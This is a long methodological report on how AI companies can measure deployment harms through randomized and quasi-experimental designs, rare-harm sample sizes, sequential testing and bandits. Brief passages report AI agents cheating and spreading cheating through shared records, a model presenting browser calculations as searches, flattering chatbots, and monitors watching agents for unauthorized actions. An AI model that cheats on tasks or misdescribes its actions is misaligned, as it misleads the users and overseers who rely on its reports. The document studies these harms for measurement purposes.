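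Companies can also measure how much spillovers distort a user-level experiment. For *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), researchers grouped Airbnb listings into clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to one of two experiments, one that randomized individual listings and one that randomized whole clusters. The gap between the two results indicates how much interference there was. An AI company could do the same with its business customers, mixing old and new agents within each customer in one half and giving each customer in the other half a single version.

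Group assignment costs precision, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. The usual measure of this cost is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than people in different groups and 1 if they all have the same outcome. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of groups of 20 with ρ = 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so a trial that assigns whole groups needs almost twice as many people as one that assigns people individually.

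Randomizing by firm reduces the effective sample size much more when firms are large, even if ρ is small. If 100 firms have 1,000 employees each and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99, so the 100,000 employees provide about as much information as 9,100 individually assigned ones. Making the firms ten times as large raises the effective sample size only to about 9,900, and no number of employees per firm can raise it above 100 / 0.01 = 10,000. The company needs more firms to exceed that limit, which is a serious obstacle when the harm is rare and the sample has to be large.

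Vaid's networks had the same problem. They contained 2,292 agents besides the planted ones, but if ρ was 0.05, which is only a guess, those agents provided about as much information as 218 independent ones. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbors were also linked to each other, but Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

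Randomizing a release by region doesn't isolate its effect on fraud, since fraudsters in one country can target people in another. A company could instead randomize protection for potential victims, for example by warning some users when they paste in a message that looks like a scam. That would measure the value of the warning, but not the harm done by the model the fraudsters use.

### Randomizing the order of a rollout

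A randomized rollout can also go group by group until every group has the new version. Statisticians call this a stepped wedge, after the shape it makes in a table:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New |

In February the company compares group A with groups B and C, and in March A and B with C. A news story or a school holiday affects the waiting groups too, so it doesn't distort the comparison. In April no group is still waiting, so the company has nothing to compare with. A real trial needs many firms in each group.

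A staggered rollout suits an AI agent that acts inside customers' computer systems, with security incidents as the outcome, because a vendor often can't supply everyone at once and firms that have reorganized their work around an agent won't want to give it back. Xiong (2019), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts*, works out the best pace for introducing a treatment that is hard to remove. If treatment in one period affects outcomes only in that period, the share of groups that have it should rise in a straight line, for example from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five periods. If the effect lasts longer, the share should still start small and end large, but follow a curve.

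A stepped wedge assumes that the waiting groups don't change their behavior in anticipation of switching. The analysis also has to allow for effects that grow over time. Suppose an agent causes more incidents the longer a firm relies on it. An analyst who compares firms that have just switched with firms that switched three months ago may conclude that switching is safe, because the earlier firms are doing worse. Comparing the new switchers only with firms that are still waiting avoids this mistake.

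### Switching everyone back and forth

When people affect each other so widely that no division into groups will contain the spillovers, a company can randomize time periods instead. In a switchback experiment, the whole system runs on one version at a time, and the company randomly picks the version for each period, such as a day or an hour. The difference in outcomes between periods on the new version and periods on the old one estimates the effect of moving the entire system to the new version, provided that one period doesn't affect the next.

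This design would suit a change to the monitor that watches a large team of agents for unauthorized actions, because alarms and blocked actions happen many times an hour and a company can change the monitor's settings immediately. The design would be useless for studying emotional dependence, because a user who grew attached to a chatbot on Monday would still be attached on Tuesday.

Statisticians call such lingering effects carryover, and even mild carryover makes estimates much less precise. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies systems in which these effects fade quickly. In a standard switchback experiment of length T, the error shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) without carryover, so to halve the error, a company would have to run the experiment eight times as long instead of four. Hu and Wager show that discarding the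 data from just after each switch recovers most of the lost precision.

Vaid's experiments suggest that a company should start new agents and clear the shared record each time it switches versions. Otherwise, cheating that carries over from one version will be attributed to the other. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

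A switchback experiment also provides less information than the volume of data suggests. Twelve weeks of daily switches produce only 84 assignments, even if there are millions of conversations. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes this point and warns that dropping the start of each period further reduces the usable comparisons. Shorter periods give more assignments but more carryover. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of switchback experiments to find out how long the carryover lasts. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution when switching is costly or the system is changing rapidly, and both are often true of AI products.

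### Keeping a holdout group

A holdout group suits features that might do harm slowly, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations or a companion personality.

The best evidence on whether this is worthwhile comes from online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months.

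But the exceptions include changes to the quality of content. In one experiment, Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality controls, notably those against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. Flattery from a chatbot might well have a similar effect, pleasing people at first and irritating them later. The reassuring evidence is also limited to activity and revenue, which may be poor measures of harm. And platforms tend to stop experiments early when the effects are large, so the long ones mostly cover changes with modest effects.

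A long-term holdout is also expensive, because the company has to keep an old model running, pay engineers to maintain it, and repair security flaws in both versions. The new version keeps changing, so after a year the difference between the holdout group and everyone else is the combined effect of all the updates. To learn which update caused any harm, the company would need short experiments on individual updates. People in the holdout group may also leave for a rival's newer product, and the company would have to keep track of them after they left.

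### Inviting people at random

A company may be unable to withhold a feature because it has already released it or promised it to every subscriber. It can still encourage a randomly chosen group of users to use the feature, through an email or a notice in the app. Outside researchers can do the same with any public chatbot, for instance by paying for the subscriptions of randomly chosen people.

Suppose 60% of the people the company invites use the feature, compared with 20% of everyone else, and the invited group suffers 5.2 harms per 1,000 against 5.0. People chose for themselves whether to use the feature, but chance decided who got an invitation, so the invitation caused the extra 0.2 harms per 1,000. It also caused an extra 40% of people to use the feature. If the invitation did harm only by getting people to use the feature, all the extra harm fell on that 40%, and the effect on them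 was

(5.2 − 5.0) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 harms per 1,000.

This estimate depends on several assumptions. Invitations must be assigned at random, and they must persuade some people to use the feature without putting off anyone who would otherwise have used it. One person's invitation must not affect another person's outcome. The invitation must also affect harm only by changing whether people use the feature. This last assumption is easy to violate, since an email that says "talk to us when you feel low" might itself upset somebody. If the email caused half of the extra 0.2 harms, the effect of the feature would be 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, half the estimate. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any error in the 0.2, including sampling error, by 2.5.

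The result applies only to people who use the feature because of the invitation, not to the 40% who ignored it or the 20% who would have used the feature anyway. The 20% may be the ones to worry about, such as lonely people who seek out a companion.

Dillon and colleagues used the same calculation in the Copilot experiment, where some workers with access rarely used it and some without access obtained licenses anyway. Access saved workers an average of 1.3 hours a week on email. For workers who became regular users because they had access, the estimate was 3.6 hours, with regular use defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. That estimate is probably too high because it counts any time saved by less frequent users as if regular users had saved it.

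For a release decision, the effect of being offered a feature may matter more than the effect of using it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) makes this point about schools, which can choose whether to allow AI but can't force students to use it. Likewise, an AI company decides what to offer. The effect of use is more helpful for predicting what will happen when a feature few people have tried becomes popular.

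### Judging an update from an earlier trial

Chen and Oberst's method puts bounds on the effect of an untested model by using cases where an old and a new model would have produced the same output.

Suppose a hospital system alerts a doctor when a patient's risk score passes 70. A trial has compared these alerts with no alerts, and the hospital now wants to raise the threshold to 80. The trial's alert group already includes patients above 80 who received alerts, and its control group includes patients below 80 who did not. The hospital can combine their outcomes to estimate the effect of the new threshold without running another trial.

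But doctors may trust the new alerts more if fewer of them are false. Chen and Oberst therefore assume that, for the same alert, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. If the model with the higher threshold performs better, the trial results give a lower bound on how well patients would do. They also assume that when the system gives no alert, doctors act as they would without it.

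If the hospital wants to lower the threshold to 60 instead, it has no trial data on alerts for patients between 60 and 70. The method can only place their survival rate between 0% and 100%. If they are 10% of patients, this alone leaves a gap of 10 percentage points between the lower and upper bounds on overall survival.

The method is useful because better predictions don't guarantee better outcomes. In a simulation by Chen and Oberst, one untested model predicts illness correctly for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%. Yet 48% of patients survive with the more accurate model and 71% with the other, because many of the accurate model's alerts are for obviously sick patients, whom doctors are already watching. Using only data from a trial of two different models, and ignoring sampling error, the method gives a lower bound of 70% for survival with the less accurate model. That is higher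 than the 57% achieved with the better of the two tested models.

AI companies could use this for safeguards with only a few possible outputs, such as a classifier that decides when to show a crisis message. A first trial should include at least two thresholds, since Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models at once. That covers more of the outputs a later model might produce. It also lets researchers check the assumptions, which imply that where two models gave the same output, patients shouldn't do worse with the better one.

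A new chatbot, however, almost never writes exactly the same reply as the old one, so very few cases overlap, and the bounds would be almost as wide as the range of possible outcomes. Randomness in a model's choice of replies might create some overlap, but a company would generally still need a new trial for a major new chatbot.

### Comparisons without a lottery

Companies already make many decisions by a cutoff, and cases just above and just below it are often nearly alike. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses this to study Facebook, which scored comments for violence and incitement and automatically deleted those above a certain score. The paper draws on 412 million comments and compares those just above the cutoff with those just below it. In threads of up to 20 comments, a deletion reduced later rule-breaking,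 even by other people. According to the paper, an experiment would have been difficult because leaving some users unmoderated would expose others to harmful comments, and malicious users might exploit the gap.

An AI company could make the same kind of comparison in a program that gives powerful cybersecurity tools to applicants above a certain vetting score. It would have to assume that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that applicants can't manipulate their scores to get over it. The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff, so the company couldn't use it to predict what would happen if it lowered the cutoff a lot, which is probably what it most wants to know.

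When a release reaches some regions before others, an evaluator can compare how outcomes change over time in the two sets of regions, as with the Australian delay to ChatGPT for Teens. In *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, Chowdhury gives the hypothetical example of a platform that introduces AI moderation in a few regions first because it lacks computing capacity. The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sets of regions would have changed by the same amount without the AI. If no single region is a good match, the evaluator can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of regions whose combined outcomes closely tracked the treated region's before the release. This assumes that the two would have stayed close without the release.

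Chowdhury prefers such methods partly because they fit the way companies already release software, and because people might object to a company that randomly withholds something useful. That objection is weaker in this example because the platform can't serve every region at once, so some must wait anyway. Choosing the order at random would be little trouble for the platform and would give better reason to believe the regions were comparable. Non-random comparisons are more valuable when someone else sets the order, such as when a regulator delays a feature in one country.

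Without a comparison group, an evaluator can extend the trend from before the release and check whether later outcomes depart from it. For AI products, that trend is often erratic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but an evaluator who only compares outcomes before and after a release can easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for the effect of the new model.

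The same paper tests replaying old conversations with a new model, a method that assumes the replay resembles real use. Most predictions were roughly right. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned the model using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate later observed was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Simulating the users as well requires further assumptions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) concludes that an A/B test on simulated people is correct "only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would help most.

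The most prominent safety comparison without a lottery is between Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, compared them over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles and counts only crashes that caused injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer of these crashes than the company would expect from human drivers.

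Such figures assume that human drivers would have crashed at the comparison rate on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. They also assume that crashes involving human drivers and driverless cars are recorded equally often, and *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) points out that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through. The institute's results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

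The overall gap is so large that the conclusion probably holds despite these doubts. For Waymo to be no safer, human drivers on its routes would have to crash less than a third as often as the comparison drivers did. In San Francisco, they would have to crash about two thirds as often, which is more plausible. A ride-hailing company that used both driverless and human-driven cars could settle the question by randomly assigning one or the other to passengers willing to take either.

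Chatbots are much harder to judge this way. Police and insurers have counted crashes for decades, and crash rates per mile can be compared across drivers, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often people come to harm after confiding in a friend. Most model updates also probably change the rate of harm by far less than 68%, so a modest difference between the groups could produce the whole apparent effect.

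### Releases that cannot be randomized

A company that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can't keep a comparison group without access. It could still choose the publication date at random, but that gives it only one random assignment. Suppose it picks one of 20 weeks, and the largest weekly jump in cyberattacks occurs in that week. This would happen one time in 20 even if publication had no effect, and no result from this design could be stronger evidence than that. In practice attacks would probably rise slowly as people learned to use the model, which would be even harder to tie to one date.

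While the company still hosts the model on its own servers, it can run a narrower experiment by letting a random half of a group of vetted security researchers retrain the model and counting how many remove its safeguards. It would learn what skilled, well-meaning people can do with that access, but not what attackers would do with the weights.

A lottery for access cannot isolate the effects of announcing a powerful model, because rivals may hurry their own releases no matter who gets to use it. Comparison with a control group also cannot measure a harm that would reach everyone. If a new model enabled someone to start an epidemic, people who had kept the old version would fall ill too. The company has to judge that risk before release, from laboratory tests and from what it knows about the people who might try to cause such harm.

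## How many people must be exposed to learn about a rare harm?

The number depends mainly on how rare the harm is. A company testing a new version needs about 235,000 people in each group to detect a one-fifth drop in the share of users who show signs of planning suicide. To detect the same drop in a harm that affects one user in a million, it needs about 350 million people in each group. Together, those two groups would include most of the people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

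### The sample-size formula

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two rates:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of people needed in each group. The rates of harm on the old and new versions are p₁ and p₂, so p₁ − p₂ is the effect the company wants to detect. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. The significance level, α, is the probability of a false alarm when the two versions are equally harmful. Researchers usually set it at 5%, which makes the first z equal to 1.96. Statistical power, 1 − β, is the probability that the experiment detects an effect of the stated size if it exists. The usual choice is 80%, which makes the second z equal to 0.84. The square of the sum of the two z values is then about 7.85.

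According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that came to 1.2 million people a week, by the count in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A 20% reduction would bring the rate down to 0.12%, so

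n = 7.85 × (0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.0012 × 0.9988) / 0.0003² ≈ 235,000.

The same formula gives the other numbers in this table:

| Rate of harm on the old version | People per group to detect a 20% fall | People per group to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 235,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 470,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 350 million | 47 million |

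The company has to expose enough people to observe a certain number of harms. To detect a 20% fall, it has to observe about 350 harms on the old version and 280 on the new one, whether that takes thousands of people or hundreds of millions. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) notes that halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. Detecting a 10% fall from 0.15% would take about 990,000 people per group.

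A company can expose fewer people to the new version if it makes the group on the old version larger. With ten people on the old version for each one on the new, exposing about 118,000 people is enough to detect the 20% fall from 0.15%, half as many as with equal groups. Enlarging the old-version group beyond that helps very little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the group on the new version.

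The usual settings may be wrong for a safety test. Gan notes that allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss reflects a greater concern about false alarms. For a new chatbot, a miss may be worse, because it leaves a harmful product in use, whereas a false alarm delays a product. Allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss would raise the required number from 235,000 to about 324,000, which a large company could easily enroll.

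Real tests also lose power when people don't stick to the version they were assigned. Hickey and colleagues describe a trial of two heart bypass operations in which 16.4% of the patients assigned to one operation didn't receive it. If 20% of a chatbot's test group went back to the old version, a 20% effect would shrink to 16% across the whole group, and the company would need about 1.6 times as many people to detect it.

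### When a test finds no harm

If nobody in a test of n people is harmed, the true rate of harm is probably below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If each person has a chance p of being harmed, the probability that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That probability is 5% when np is about 3, so if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would end with nobody harmed.

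Suppose 10,000 people try a new model and none is harmed. The rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 240,000 of 800 million users. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need 3 million people to try the model with none harmed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that treating such an upper bound as an estimate can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is.

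The rule works best for harms that would never happen without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller. Finding no liver problems would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Chatbot companies have the same problem with suicide, since some of their users would die by suicide whichever version they used.

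Finding no cases of harm is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked hard for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many people they studied, and for how long. A company that relies on complaints could easily miss the worst cases, because people who are hospitalized or die may never complain.

### When one event is too many

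Suppose one person among 500 million users would use a new model to kill a million people. The average harm is 200 deaths per 100,000 users, which is enormous. But a test on 10 million randomly chosen users has a 98% chance of leaving that person out, and will then record no deaths. The other 2% of the time, the attacker gets the model through the test. A company can't use the average from such a test to decide on a release, because nearly all the harm comes from one event that the test will either miss or help to cause.

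A developer can study the model's behavior without exposing anyone. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave safely throughout a small beta test and still give a dangerous answer somewhere among billions of requests. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting such an answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

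For each request in a test set, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives a dangerous answer, even if it usually refuses. They take the ten highest probabilities and extend the trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are useful for finding weaknesses before release, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when one successful misuse could be a catastrophe. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those people will send, and the misuse experiments did not include attackers who change their approach after failing.

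### Counting something more common

For harms that are rare but not catastrophic, a company can count an earlier warning sign instead of the harm itself. Conversations about suicidal plans are far more common than suicides, so a test that counts the conversations needs fewer people. But a chatbot that changed the subject whenever someone mentioned death would reduce such conversations without making anyone safer. Approval ratings similarly misled OpenAI about GPT-4o.

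Hickey and colleagues suggest combining several outcomes when one is too rare, but the most common outcome then tends to dominate the total. Suppose 15 users in 10,000 show signs of suicidal planning and 1 in 10,000 is hospitalized. If a new version lowers the planning count to 12 but raises hospitalizations to 2, the combined count falls from 16 to 14 and the version looks safer. The company should at least report each outcome separately and decide beforehand how many cases of suicidal planning it would count as equal to one hospitalization.

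Companies also need software to find these cases, since nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations. OpenAI explains that its system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the rare cases. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. When only 0.15% of users show such signs, about four in five of the people it flags don't. If the share of users showing signs fell by 20%, the share flagged would fall by only about 4%, and the test would need almost 1.7 million people per group instead of 235,000.

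Human review can recover most of that loss. If reviewers correctly removed all the false positives, about 294,000 people per group would be enough, and the reviewers would have to check only about 3,600 flagged people in total. But reviewers also make mistakes. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

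A larger sample doesn't help if the classifier works better on one version than on the other. If a new chatbot encourages people to speak more plainly, the classifier might catch 75% of the true cases instead of 60%. After reviewers removed the false positives, the new version would seem to cause 25% more harm even if it caused no more than the old one. To detect this, reviewers would also have to read a large sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag, because true cases are so rare among them.

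Another way to observe enough harms is to pool several releases. Ten tests with 35 million people per group would yield about as many harms as one test with 350 million per group. But the pooled result is an average over ten different changes. If nine did nothing and one raised harm by 50%, the average increase would be 5%, and the company might dismiss it. Pooling makes more sense for repeated tests of the same safeguard, perhaps by several companies. The pool would have to include every test, since leaving out the disappointing ones would bias the average.

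### Checking the results early

A company exposing people to a possible harm should check the results before the test ends. But repeated checks with the ordinary formula produce too many false alarms.

Suppose two versions are equally harmful. As data arrive, the measured difference in harm drifts up and down by luck. If the company looks once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. If it also looks halfway through, and stops if the difference is significant, the chance rises to about 8%. With five equally spaced looks it is 14%, and with ten it is 19%. The chance rises because a company that stops at an extreme moment never collects the data that would have brought the difference back towards zero.

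Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who checks after every observation will eventually get a false alarm if they wait long enough. They instead use the ratio of how well the data fit a range of possible effects to how well they fit no effect. If there is no effect, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. That gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. A company that raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 20 can therefore check as often as it likes and keep its chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

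*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested a method of this kind on 1,000 simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect. Checking the results after every 10 respondents severely inflated the conventional method's false alarm rate, while the new method kept its rate below 5%. Johari and colleagues' method has been part of a commercial A/B testing service since January 2015, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes a similar tool at Adobe. The main drawback is that a test needs more data to detect an effect of a given size, although it can stop much sooner if the effect turns out to be large.

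Before a safety test, the company should write down two rules. It might stop for signs of harm when the ratio reaches 5, accepting false alarms up to 20% of the time, but require much stronger evidence before declaring the new version safer. A test that stops early tends to exaggerate the size of the effect.

### When the information is worth the exposure

Suppose version A causes 3 harms per 100,000 users, and version B causes either 2 or 4. If a company gives each version to 10 million people, A will cause about 300 harms and B about 200 or 400. Chance would typically change that difference of 100 by only 22 to 26 harms, so the company can tell which version is better with very little doubt.

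If B is worse, the test causes about 100 extra harms, but it prevents about 5,000 if the company would otherwise have released B to 500 million users. If B is better and the company would otherwise have kept A, the test prevents about 5,000 harms by giving the company a reason to switch. Whether it is fair to impose the 100 extra harms on randomly chosen people is a separate question.

A smaller test would be even better. With 5 million people per group, a worse B would cause only 50 extra harms during the test. If the company then chose the version that had caused fewer harms, it would wrongly choose B about 0.4% of the time. That mistake would cause 5,000 extra harms, which adds 19 on average, for an expected total of 69 instead of 100. With 3 million people per group, the total rises to about 126 because wrong choices become more common. The best size depends on how much harm a wrong choice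 would cause, which the standard formula leaves out.

Testing is less attractive when few people will use the product afterwards. If only 10 million people would later use B, a test with 10 million people on B would cause as many extra harms as it could prevent. A short product life has the same effect. If a successor will replace B six months after its launch date and the test takes five months, the result can guide only one month of use. Waiting also keeps everyone outside the test on A, which is worse for them if B is better.

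The company's prior beliefs matter less than one might expect. Let q be the probability that B is worse, n the number of people who would test B, and N the number of later users. Counting only these harms, testing B is better than keeping A if

(1 − q)N > (2q − 1)n.

With 10 million testers and 500 million later users, this holds until the company is about 98% sure that B is worse. But the calculation assumes that the company can withdraw B and that doing so would stop the harm. If B's weights could leak during the test, or an attacker could use B to start an epidemic, withdrawing B afterwards would prevent little, and the test could cause much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

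### A regulator that decides how large the test is

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator makes this calculation. One developer sells an AI product to a population of N identical households over two periods. The product benefits its users but may harm them, and may harm everyone else in proportion to the number of users. Nobody knows how bad the harm is, and the developer is more optimistic than society. The developer can sell to a limited number of people in the first period, observe what happens, and withdraw the product before the second.

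Making the developer pay for the damage would work if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. But if the regulator expects $10 million of damage and the developer expects $1 million, a product worth $5 million looks profitable to the developer even with full liability. Liability deters the developer even less if it can go bankrupt before paying in full. The regulator could instead charge in advance for expected damage, but the right charge depends on the developer's private beliefs, and the developer would pretend to be more worried so that it could pay less.

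In the model, the best policy is a limit on the number of users. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it orders a beta test of limited size, and then either approves the product for everyone or withdraws it. A test on μ people produces useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number that guarantees it and α is between 0 and 1. The best size is

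μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Λ measures the expected later gain per person from having the information relative to the expected net harm from each extra tester, and it includes the weight on the future. With invented values of N = 500 million, κ = 10 million, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.02, the regulator would order a test on 2.5 million people, and the test would have a 50% chance of being informative. If a shorter product life halved Λ, the best test would shrink to 625,000 people. If the release is irreversible, a test has no value in the model, so the regulator approves or forbids the product according to its expected effects.

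The regulator's limit is a maximum, because the optimistic developer always wants to test on more people than society would choose. More information also always helps the developer in the model, but a real company might prefer a small test, or none, if the results could be used against it in court.

The more serious gap is that the model omits how a beta test reveals harm. It has no comparison group, so in the model a test on trusted customers produces as much information as a test on a random sample of the same size. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the testing they have in mind. If confounding makes the results of such a test misleading, adding more testers won't fix them. The model supports limiting early access, but it provides no reason to choose the early users at random.

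Its policy conclusion also depends on the assumptions. In a 2023 version, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro found that mandatory testing should come with liability, at least when testing is cheap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a related problem and recommends a fixed tax and a hard limit on use, which the regulator adjusts only as its beliefs about the risk change. That would let a release grow in several steps instead of two. Competition between countries, which Guerreiro and colleagues leave out, would make any such limit harder to maintain.

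### Shifting users during the test

A company can also reduce exposure by changing each new user's odds of getting B as results come in. Statisticians call these methods bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines has a similar problem: finding the best one while losing as little as possible. In one common version, each new user's probability of getting B equals the probability, given the results so far, that B is better.

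Suppose B is the worse version in the earlier example, and each version has gone to a million people. B will have caused about 40 harms and A about 30. An algorithm with no prior information about the rates would estimate about an 88% chance that B is worse and give B to only 12% of the next users, while an ordinary test would keep giving it to half of them.

This works only if harms appear soon enough for the algorithm to use them in assigning later users. The algorithm also optimizes whatever outcome the company chooses, so a bandit that rewarded thumbs-up ratings would move users towards a flattering model faster than an ordinary A/B test would.

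Changing the odds can also bring back the confounding that randomization was supposed to remove. Suppose versions A and B are equally harmful, and a million people join the test each week. In the first week, half get each version, and both versions cause 6 harms per 100,000 people. B happens to look worse early on, so in the second week the algorithm gives it to only 10% of new users. That week, harm falls to 3 per 100,000 on both versions for some unrelated reason. Over the two weeks, A causes 57 harms among 1.4 million people, or 4.1 per 100,000, and B causes 33 among 600,000, or 5.5 per 100,000. B looks about a third worse because a larger share of its users joined in the first week, when both versions caused more harm.

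Comparing people only with others who joined in the same week removes this error, provided the company has recorded each person's odds of getting each version. Even when conditions stay the same, a simple average is biased against a version whose early results are poor by chance, because the algorithm then gives it fewer users and its average has less chance to recover. Ordinary significance tests don't account for this. The company also ends up with an imprecise estimate of how harmful the rejected version was, which matters if it wants to learn what went wrong. It can limit these problems by giving each version to at least 10% of new users until the test ends, unless the stopping rule for harm takes effect first.

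## Can the randomness already in AI systems do the work?

Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. A company that keeps the right records can use this randomness to learn how a particular kind of reply affects users, without running a separate experiment. It can't learn the effect of a whole new model or of months of use this way. Many safeguards involve no randomness, so a company would have to add some to learn what they do.

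### What a filter hides

The assignment probability is the known chance that a given user or request would receive a given version or response. We can learn from records what an option does only for requests whose assignment probability for that option was above zero, a condition statisticians call positivity. If a filter blocks every request that scores above 50, those requests have no chance of getting through, and collecting more data won't show what would have happened if they had.

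*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, explains how the payments company Stripe dealt with this problem. Stripe's model gives each card payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores. Stripe usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, but a blocked payment can't be disputed. Stripe therefore couldn't tell how many honest customers it was turning away. It also had trouble training a replacement model, because its records no longer contained the fraud that the current model was catching. In Manapat's example, a model trained in the same way a year later performs much worse, mainly because this fraud is missing from the records and not because criminals have become cleverer.

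Stripe's remedy was to let a few of the payments through at random. Suppose its model would block 10,000 payments, and Stripe lets each one through with a probability of 5%. About 500 go through, and 150 of those prove legitimate. Each of the 150 stands for 1/0.05 = 20 payments, so the model would have wrongly blocked about 150 × 20 = 3,000. To get this estimate, Stripe has to accept 350 fraudulent payments.

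The general formula is the inverse-probability estimator:

estimated total = Σ DᵢYᵢ / pᵢ

Here Yᵢ is 1 if payment i is legitimate and 0 if not, pᵢ is its probability of being let through, and Dᵢ is 1 if Stripe did let it through. The formula never uses Yᵢ for a blocked payment, because Dᵢ is then 0. The formula's total is right on average because a payment with a 5% chance of being let through counts 20 times when it is let through. Dividing the total by the number of payments gives an average, and the difference between the averages for two options gives a causal effect.

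The price of a small probability is a large variance. If Stripe makes a separate random draw for each payment, the variance of the estimate is

Σ Yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ,

which grows roughly in proportion to 1/pᵢ when pᵢ is small. If 3,000 of the 10,000 payments really are legitimate, the estimate will typically miss by the amounts in the last column:

| Chance of being let through | Payments let through | Weight of each | Typical error |
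|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 55 |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 240 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 200 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,730 |

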